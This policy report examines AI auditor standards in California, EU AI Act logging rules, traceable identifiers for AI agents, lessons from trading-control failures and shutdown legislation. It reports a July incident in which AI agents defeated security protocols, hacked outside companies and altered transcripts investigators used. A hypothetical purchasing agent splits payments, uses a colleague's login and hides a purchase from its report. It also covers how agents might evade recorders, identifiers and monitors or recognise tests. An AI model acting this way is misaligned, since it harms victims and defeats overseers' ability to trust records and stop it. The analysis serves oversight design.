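Financial auditors work under professional standards and can lose their licences. California has begun to build a similar system for AI. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two connected bills: AB 1405, on a registry of independent AI auditors, and SB 813, on the standards they apply.

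The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the second bill as it stood on 1 July. The bill would create a commission by July 2027 with members from AI businesses, academia, civil society, labour, the accountancy board and the attorney general's office. The commission would write two kinds of standards. A minimum compliance standard would help an auditor decide whether a system meets state law requirements. An advanced safety standard would set further criteria, including whether the risk is appropriate given the system's foreseeable use and misuse, and whether the system needs continuing supervision.

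Under the bill, only auditors with demonstrated expertise could qualify as "independent verification organisations", which are expected to apply the advanced standards. The commission would also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors from the register, taking into account conflicts of interest, poor documentation and false statements in audit reports.

The difference between the standards could be large for a developer of frontier models. An ordinary auditor might check whether the company followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. A verification organisation could also assess whether the framework is adequate, which SB 53 leaves the developer to judge.

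The July version did not make a developer liable merely for failing to meet one of the commission's standards. Omidyar Network, a supporter, described the two bills together as a voluntary framework. The pressure to hire an auditor would therefore have to come from customers, insurers or another law. Illinois's audit requirement is one such law, and it calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Few such standards exist for AI, and California's commission could help supply them.

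Business groups had used that gap to argue against earlier auditing bills. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the current supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors need professional standards and real consequences for misconduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the missing framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits. The Chamber still opposed SB 813 unless lawmakers amended it, arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. In response, the committee suggested more staff or specialist working groups.

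### How far to rely on outside assessors

The best practical argument for outside assessors is that their reviews have already brought new information to light. METR's reviewers gave the public a less favorable account of Anthropic's monitoring than the company's own report had. Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Preparing for an outside review may lead a company to check its own records more carefully.

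Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require such checks. In a June essay quoted in the committee's analysis, he proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four risks, including loss of control, with power to block the release of models that fail. A company with billions to spend on compliance could bear such a rule more easily than a small competitor could, but the rule would bind Anthropic too.

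Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, its staff are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

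A month later, Anthropic announced terms that give it no veto over METR's reports, which addresses part of this criticism. But METR's authority still comes from Anthropic. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A proposed bill, AB 1, would make embedded evaluators mandatory.

Capacity is a problem even for a fully independent evaluator. If METR's six staff at Anthropic divided up the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, each would have more than 1.5 million to read. They would have to use AI models to read them, as Anthropic did, and then decide how far to trust the models' work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which should ease the shortage.

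Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it is paying Accenture, its evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company considers pooled or government funding better. Until such funding exists, an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to avoid offending its client. A register that can remove auditors for conflicts of interest would discourage the worst cases, but it would do little about an auditor's mild reluctance to press a paying client.

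Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports open questions about the science of evaluation and the independence of the field. Cotra, who writes in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate important questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival developers could then copy precautions that work, outside researchers could draw their own conclusions, and everybody could see which evaluators had done a poor job.

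Cotra's argument is persuasive for loss of control in particular. A commission in California can write a sensible standard for keeping records or securing a test environment, and an auditor can check whether a developer meets it. But no one can currently measure how likely a model is to resist control well enough to certify that it is unlikely to do so.

However, publishing the evidence conflicts with confidentiality, and Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. The July investigators described their methods but did not release their prompts or code. Some material about how a model evades restrictions would be dangerous to publish in any form. The public cannot check that material and has to trust the evaluator's judgement, so the evaluator's independence matters most there.

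### Checks on models that stay inside the company

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards should cover public releases and also risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The July intrusion, in which most of the agents ran on an internal model, supports this view. So does Anthropic's risk report, in which the company considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use.

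An outside check made just before release would miss much of the danger from internal use, because by then a developer may have spent months using the model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. The confidential summaries on internal use that SB 53 requires are no substitute for an outside check, because the developer writes those too.

Companies are wary of making binding commitments about internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI has criticised Anthropic for adopting a compliance framework that contains none. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Precautions do have to change as models change, but an auditor who checks a company against its own commitments cannot enforce rules on internal deployment that the company has not adopted.

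METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot outside assessment of agents that AI developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI chose to take part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The assessment period ended on 16 March, about ten weeks before the first warning signs at OpenAI.

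## Activity logs and identifiers for AI agents

Outside evaluators need records to examine an agent's past behaviour, and victims need to know whose agent harmed them before they can seek redress. The EU AI Act will require such records for some AI systems from December 2027. Researchers have proposed going further for agents by also giving each one an identifier that can be traced to a responsible person or company.

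### What the EU will require, and when

The AI Act's logging rules cover "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its use, such as deciding which employees to promote. The Act divides the logging duties between the system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may present a risk or when someone has substantially modified it. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The article mostly lets the provider choose which events to log. It sets a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must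 log at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to what a log might contain. For a system that delivers insulin, the agency suggests recording the time and amount of each dose, the patient's blood glucose before and after, and any alert. Its general list includes the model's version and settings, the source of the input data, and the identity of the user or system that logged the event.

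Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so if a third company stores them, the provider and the deployer may each argue that the duty is not theirs. Six months can also be too short. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 incident until August, when a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted them.

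The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to implement. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the authorities.

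None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for the logging rule.

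Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. AESIA lists two draft standards that deal with logging. Until the standards bodies finish them, providers have no agreed European standard for how detailed a log should be.

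Many agents will remain outside these rules even in 2028, because the Act classifies systems by their use, not by how independently they act. An agent that orders office supplies would probably not be high-risk, even if it could spend a company's money without approval.

### From an identifier to a responsible person

Three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out much of the thinking on how to trace agents. The first, by Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. (It uses "deployer" for the company that runs an agent and offers it to users. The AI Act uses the same word for the organisation that uses the system, so "operator" is a clearer name for the company running the agent.)

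The operator gives each running copy of an agent its own identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls such a copy an instance, which is roughly one user's session. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one. One part of the identifier would name the system and another the instance, much as a car has a model name and a chassis number. The identifier could link to a description of the system, its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created it or that it created.

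The operator's software then attaches the identifier to what the agent does, for example as a line in the header of a request to another company's software. The recipient needs to know that the identifier is genuine. Ordinary internet encryption protects against changes in transit, and a digital signature protects against forgery. To stop an attacker from attaching a real identifier to a different agent, the operator also needs a cryptographic link between the identifier and the particular output.

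The next step is to link the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding and compares it to a car's number plate and the register behind it. Somebody checks the user's identity and connects it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it for a legal claim, so a shop dealing with the agent would not have to see it. The link does not settle who is to blame, since an employee, a manager and their company may share responsibility.

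Activity logs record what the agent received and what it did. The operator can log the whole session, while an outside service can log only the requests that reach it. The operator's log is therefore better for explaining the agent's behaviour, while the service's log is better for establishing the effects of the agent's actions. Real-time monitoring is a separate measure and may leave no record. For example, a messaging app may delete a harmful message without keeping a copy.

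When an agent misbehaves, someone has to be able to revoke its access. A service can cancel the agent's access token, the digital key that lets it in, but a token normally works for only one service, so the agent can keep using others. If the agent presented the same identifier everywhere, several services could report it to its operator, which could shut the agent down. A service could also give agents a separate access channel and close it in an emergency without locking out human customers.

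An auditor could also certify that, for instance, a person regularly reviews an agent's actions, and withdraw the certificate if that stopped being true. The value of a certificate depends on who issues it. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

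Identifiers do little good until other companies recognise them, but a tool that lets users reject or undo an agent's actions helps even its first user. In the ID paper, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with identifiers, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They suggest that services could limit the rate of requests from agents without identifiers, but should not block them.

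### An unauthorised purchase through two intermediaries

Suppose that the office manager of a small firm asks an assistant agent to buy printer paper for up to €200. The assistant passes the job to a purchasing company's agent, which passes it to a marketplace's agent, which buys a €4,000 printer from a shop. With the accounts and access keys that companies use now, the records might look like this:

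| Who holds the records | What they show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The order, the payment and the marketplace's account | Whom the marketplace was buying for |
| Marketplace (second intermediary) | A request for a printer, sent with the purchasing company's key | The assistant and its user |
| Purchasing company (first intermediary) | The request it received from the assistant's operator and the request it sent on | The user's name |
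| Assistant's operator | The user's account, the €200 instruction, the model version and the session | Everything after the assistant handed over the job |
| Developer of the assistant's model | The operator's account and the model version | The user's name and the purchase |

An investigator starting from the shop has to go through three more companies to reach the user. The companies share no reference number, so the investigator must match their records by time and item. Only the assistant's operator can name the small firm, which is the deployer under the AI Act. Each of the three agents could run on a different model, so there may be three answers to which model was responsible.

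The chain is most likely to break at the purchasing company, because only its records show both a request for paper and a request for a printer. If it keeps no logs, the investigator has an instruction to spend €200 and an order for €4,000, with no evidence of how one became the other. The operator can say that its agent asked for paper, and the marketplace can say that its agent bought what the customer requested.

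Linked identifiers would close part of this gap. If each agent's identifier pointed back to the agent that gave it the job, the investigator could trace the order straight to the original session. In the ID paper, Chan and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a user's agent creates several others to make scam calls. They conclude that identifiers could save the police time but might not reveal anything that tracing internet addresses could not. They leave for later work a problem close to this one, in which one operator supplies another. The link to the user would be lost if any company failed to pass the identifier on.

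Even a complete chain of identifiers would not show what the user had authorised. Each request would also have to include the €200 limit, preferably with the user's digital signature, and each agent would have to record the limit it received. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related criticism that current logs typically record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the example, the marketplace's log could look normal, because its agent received a request for a printer and bought one.

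The identifiers would also help with revocation, because they would let the marketplace refuse requests from this session alone. Without them, it could block the purchasing company's key, but that would cut off all of the company's other customers. Neither measure would cancel the printer order, nor would a stop button on the assistant, which had finished its part before the order reached the shop.

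### When the agent resists control

An assistant that makes an honest mistake leaves accurate records. But suppose its training rewarded it for completing orders, and it now treats the spending limit as an obstacle. It could split the €4,000 into 20 payments of €200, use a colleague's saved login so that the payments are logged under the wrong person's name, or leave the printer out of its report to the office manager.

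*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, an advantage over human agents. But if the agent writes the record, the record is only as trustworthy as the agent. AESIA's guide calls for protection against tampering by unauthorised users. An agent with permission to write to its own log is an authorised user, so that protection would not stop it from writing false entries.

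A sounder design puts the recorder outside the agent. A separate program receives all of the agent's requests, copies each one before sending it on, and stores the copy where the agent's credentials do not work. Each entry can also contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. In July, OpenAI's agents altered some of the transcripts that investigators later used to reconstruct the intrusion.

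An external recorder misses any action that does not pass through it. If the agent finds another route to the internet, the log will not show what the agent does there. The best evidence may then come from the organisation the agent contacted, whose logs the agent would have to attack separately.

Identifiers have the same weakness. An agent trying to avoid its overseers has no reason to present one, so the operator's software must attach it, and outside services must restrict agents that lack one. The agent might then pose as a human customer on an ordinary website, and tests for telling people from software are unreliable. It might also start a second agent with a different operator and copy its instructions across, leaving no link between them. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues say that no methods exist for determining when one agent has created another.

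A stolen identifier could also incriminate an innocent user, who may lack the expertise to show that the system was at fault. The ID paper therefore advises investigators not to treat identifiers as conclusive evidence.

Unlike records, a real-time monitor could stop the first unauthorised purchase by holding any payment above €200 until the office manager approved it. But the monitor could catch only behaviour that it recognised at once, so it would probably miss the 20 smaller payments unless it was programmed to add them up. Investigators who later found that pattern in the logs could add it to the monitor's rules.

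Traceability may change the behaviour of companies more than that of agents. An operator that expects losses to be traced back to it has a reason to set tighter spending limits before the agent starts work. That incentive is weaker if a victim cannot prove which operator was involved, or if the law gives the victim no claim.

### Agents that people run themselves

Anyone can download an openly released model, add software tools and run it as an agent on a private computer, where no operator watches the session or attaches an identifier. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or its Article 50 transparency rules. The Act also places no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Even when a system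 is high-risk, a developer that only offers it for download is unlikely to control any logs of its use.

The visibility paper suggests that cloud providers could notice customers running agents on a very large scale and ask them for proof that they keep activity logs. Banks, shops and other services could require an identifier before dealing with an agent. A cloud provider would not notice a single agent running on a home computer, but a bank could still refuse its payment if it had no identifier.

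But if banks accepted only agents from a few approved operators, people would struggle to use any others, and those operators would gain great power over their users. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically. This would keep the market open, but Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. A similar certificate for agents would let a shop recognise an agent it had dealt with before, but the shop would not know whom to sue unless someone also checked the user's identity.

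### Privacy and the volume of records

A log of an agent that answers someone's email, books their medical appointments and does their shopping would record much of that person's private life. Companies could use an agent's identifier to track its user across services, as they use cookies to track people across websites. Attackers could use leaked records to find agents worth hijacking, and governments could force operators to reveal who was behind an agent. In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues also warn that reduced anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

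Companies that use AI have reason to resist logging because the records may contain trade secrets. By early 2024, some cloud providers were offering language models without lasting logs, and Google's version kept logs for only 72 hours. They would be deleted before a victim discovered an unauthorised purchase on a monthly card statement.

Operators can reduce these risks by limiting who sees the records and in how much detail. A researcher might receive only totals, a regulator might receive records without names, and an investigator with an approved request might receive one user's records. In the example, the shop would learn only that a verified person was responsible for the order. The AI Act allows such limits, because EU data protection law can override the six-month minimum.

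The length of an agent's logs is a problem even for someone with full access to them. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a warning that agents can produce thousands of words for each action. An agent that took 500 actions a day and produced 2,000 words for each would generate a million words a day. Reading one day's log at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours.

People will therefore read only samples, or entries that software has flagged. Chan and colleagues suggest that some logs might cover only actions above a certain level of significance. AESIA recommends starting from a list of known risks and deciding which events would be evidence of each. Both methods make the records manageable, but they work best for dangers that someone has foreseen. A log that left out payments below €500 would omit all 20 payments for the printer.

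An operator could instead keep the full log but review only a small part of it, so that investigators could return to the rest once they knew what to look for. This is the better choice for agents that can move money or change live systems, because the possible harm justifies the intrusion into users' privacy, but it is much harder to justify for an agent that only recommends films.

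## Limits and cut-offs in automated trading

Stockbrokers already work under several of the rules that researchers propose for AI agents. Their software sends orders faster than anyone can read them, and a fault can cost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour. US and EU law therefore require brokers to check orders automatically against set limits and to keep records that link each order to a firm. EU law also requires them to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Regulators have published detailed accounts of how these controls failed at two large firms.

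### The US market access rule

In the United States, an investor's order reaches a stock exchange through a broker, even when the investor's own software generates it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, imposes its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, on these brokers. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule both to brokers that trade directly on an exchange and to those that let customers trade through their connection.

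The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the broker to set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The broker's systems must reject any order that would exceed those limits, or that looks like a mistake because its price or size is out of range or it seems to duplicate another order.

Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million and has used $9.5 million of it. The customer's software then sends an order for $800,000 of shares. The order would bring the total to $10.3 million, so the broker's system rejects it before it reaches the exchange. The check needs no information about why the customer wants the shares.

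The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen them. However, it may hand some checks on legal compliance to a customer that is itself a registered broker, though it remains responsible for them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

### Testing and the kill function in the EU

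The EU's rules come from MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, and have applied since January 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to test a trading program away from its live systems and to have a designated person authorise the launch. Before the launch, the firm must set limits on the program's orders, positions and markets. It must also record who made each material change to the software, who approved it and when.

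Once the program is running, the firm must block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume. If the program repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader and an independent risk team must watch the trading live, and alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem.

The firm must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw everything, though the mechanism need not be one physical button. The firm must know which program and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can also cancel selectively.

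Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and it achieves little if the program keeps sending new orders. The firm must therefore also be able to shut down the program without disrupting the market.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In late July 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, updated the program that sent its orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent smaller orders until they had filled a customer's original order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to stop Power Peg and had not retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg.

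When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

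Knight had received warnings. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any system that could block orders. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

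Technicians then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The table compares the duties with the timeline. The EU rules came later, so they indicate what a similar firm would have to do today. The dollar estimates assume that positions and losses grew evenly over the 45 minutes, although the failed repair probably made them grow faster towards the end.

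| Time | What happened | Relevant duty | Likely effect of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician missed one server | Review of software changes (US general duty; explicit in the EU) | Could have prevented the whole loss |
| 8:01 | The first warning email arrived | Procedures for detecting and handling malfunctions (US) | 89 minutes to fix the fault before the market opened |
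| 9:30, within seconds | The server repeated orders it had already filled | Rejecting duplicates (US); disabling a program after too many repeats (EU) | A very small loss |
| 9:30–9:31 | Positions grew by about $2.5 million a second | A firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders (US) | With a limit of $100 million, a stop after about 40 seconds and a loss of about $7 million |
| 9:35 | Staff could see the unusual positions | Clear instructions on when to disconnect (US); kill function and shutdown (EU) | A loss of about $50 million if they had acted by then |
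| About 10:15 | Knight stopped the orders | | Actual loss of more than $460 million |

The automatic checks would have worked within a minute, whereas even a quick human decision would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Knight had placed most of its automatic checks before the faulty program, so they could not catch an error that arose inside it, and nothing adequate checked the program's output before it reached the market. One price control applied to the program but did not cover these 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened.

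The US rule had been in force for about a year. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied it after a review that mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. In October 2011 another Knight system had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its others could also send erroneous orders. An auditor of AI safety could make the same mistake by confirming that each promised safeguard exists without asking what they leave uncovered.

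In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced the first enforcement action under the market access rule, against Knight. The firm had to pay $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost, and hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### Citigroup and the limits of warnings

Ten years later, a similar failure occurred at Citigroup's London trading business, this time through human error. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

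The system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 lines visible. Some were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft blocks, apparently without realising the mistake. The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went at 8:56 to a trading algorithm that was to spread the sales over the day. Further automatic controls suspended many of those sales.

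The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by about 4 per cent. The firm lost $48 million.

The staff responsible for monitoring did not help. One team was on leave, and its replacement did not react to 284 alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices that the system had suspended an order. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

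A hard block on total order value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but the London desk had none. The limit for each stock was $2 billion, which was too high to be useful, and the firm later cut it to $250 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms, had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

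The case is good evidence for controls that nobody can override. They stopped more than half of the order before trading began and suspended most of the rest during trading. But the case does not show how often such controls work overall, because orders that brokers block in time rarely become enforcement cases. The algorithm's slow pace also limited the damage, and would have done so whatever the law required. The case also shows that warnings and human monitors can fail even at a large firm under close supervision.

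### Reconstructing an order across firms

Trading regulators also need to reconstruct events that involve many firms. For decades they asked brokers for records on forms called "blue sheets". Combining records from different sources was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). In 2012 the SEC therefore required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single Consolidated Audit Trail.

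Each firm that handles an order reports when it received the order, where it sent the order, and whether it changed, cancelled or executed it. The central database links these reports into a chain and gives them a common number, which the companies in the printer example did not have.

The audit trail took 12 years to complete. It received 154 trillion reports in 2024, and its initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million, over four times the SEC's original estimate of the annual cost. It has also raised privacy concerns, and in January 2026 the SEC stopped requiring it to hold customers' names and addresses. Investigators can still follow one customer's trades under a code, then ask the broker who the customer is. Chan and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI agents.

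On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and paying for it with public money. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. At Knight's average trading rate, about 75 trades would happen in that time. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

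### What would work for AI agents

Trading rules would transfer well to dangers that a computer can count. A company could limit how much money an agent spends, how many messages it sends or how many machines it rents. The market access rule also shows why such limits should apply to totals. In the printer example, a daily limit of €200 would have stopped the second of the agent's 20 small payments.

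Knight's experience suggests putting the check outside the agent, at the last point before its actions affect anyone else. This protects people only if the agent has no way around it. An exchange accepts orders only from firms with access to it, so a faulty program that its broker has blocked cannot trade elsewhere. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, could contact almost any computer on the open internet once they had reached it.

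Financial rules also specify who is responsible for a trading program. A broker must control the orders that customers send through its connection, and an EU firm remains responsible for compliance even when it buys its trading software from another company. A similar rule for AI could make the company that connects an agent to a payment system or a live network responsible for what the agent does there, whoever trained the model. A victim could then pursue a claim against that company without first finding out which model caused the harm.

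Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake, which gave every other broker a strong reason to check its servers. The July intrusion, by contrast, harmed Hugging Face and other outsiders, so an AI developer would need to face a larger penalty, or liability to its victims, to have a comparable reason for care.

### Faulty software and resisting software

Power Peg sent millions of unwanted orders but did not try to get around any restrictions. If Knight's systems had started rejecting its orders, it would not have looked for another broker, used a colleague's account or altered the trading records. OpenAI's agents did look for alternatives, and found one soon after the company repaired its package service.

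A successful test is weaker evidence that a limit will hold against an AI agent than against a faulty trading program. A limit that blocks a faulty program today will probably block it tomorrow, unless someone changes the software or its connections. But an agent that stays within its limits during a test may not have found a way past them yet, or it may have recognised the test.

Finance has experience with people who deliberately evade controls. The EU rules separate traders from the staff who control risk so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. They also require a firm to compare its own records with those of exchanges and other partners. These precautions may suit AI agents better than price limits do, because they are designed for cases where whoever is acting might also hide the evidence. But a dishonest trader also risks dismissal and prosecution, and there is no reason to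 assume that similar threats would deter an agent.

The other difficulty is that unsafe behaviour, unlike financial exposure, has no unit of measurement. Exposure is an amount of money, so a broker and a regulator can disagree about how much is too much and still calculate the same figure. An agent that downloads a software package, reads a settings file and logs in to a server may be doing its job or preparing an attack, and each step could look the same in both cases. A developer can ban connections to unapproved addresses, and a computer can check for them, but an agent could still do harm through an approved one.

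It is also easier to tell when trading has stopped than when an AI model has. A broker can compare its list of open orders with the exchange's, but OpenAI struggled to find every version of its internal model after the July intrusion. Any duty to shut down AI models has to deal with that problem.

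## Duties to be able to shut a system down

A law can require a company to be able to shut down its model, or to shut it down when an official orders it to. California's legislature passed a bill with the first requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In December 2026, five months after the Hugging Face intrusion, a California lawmaker introduced a bill that would let the state order a shutdown. The bills differ most in who decides that a model is too dangerous to keep running.

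### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training run, the finished model and every modified version that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe in writing when it would use this capability, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

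Because the duty began before training, it would have applied to models that a company never released. Companies that rent out computing power would also have needed a way to shut down the machines a customer was using, if the customer rented enough to train a covered model. The rental company could then have stopped those machines if the developer was unwilling to act or had lost control of its own systems.

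The bill also called for safety testing and annual outside audits (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). But the developer would have decided whether to shut a system down. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but no state office could have ordered an immediate stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for a later violation.

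*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised SB 1047, partly for "technically infeasible requirements". A developer can switch off servers it knows about, but finding every copy of a model is harder, as OpenAI discovered after the July intrusion. A duty to prepare before training might have made OpenAI keep a better inventory.

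### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a company would have faced the same strict standards whether its model helped to run a power station or answered simple questions. Neither objection concerned the shutdown requirement.

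The July intrusion gives some support to both sides of that dispute. The agents ran on large models from one of the companies SB 1047 was aimed at, so a size threshold would probably have directed regulators to the right company. But the same models were much less dangerous with the instructions and controls of OpenAI's commercial product, so the test's settings mattered a great deal, as Newsom's second objection would suggest.

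For two years after the veto, California's plans did not include a shutdown requirement. Jackson notes that the expert report Newsom commissioned, published in June 2025, does not mention a kill switch, and SB 53 does not require one.

### The executive order and the November report

On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. In the order, Newsom referred to AI agents that had worked together to defeat security protocols and hack other companies, in some cases "undetected for months". He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts.

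The agency had to consider whether four changes were feasible and likely to work:

- a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organisation checking continually that it works
- independent verifiers stationed inside large developers
- independent verification of the safety documents that developers must file
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent cases of lost control

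California Governor Newsom's order did not require any developer to build a kill switch. He ordered only advice about AI audits and a kill switch, although a summary in SMDP's *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026) states that he "orders AI audits and kill switch".

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes beyond the switch the order requested. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to companies, and independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment.

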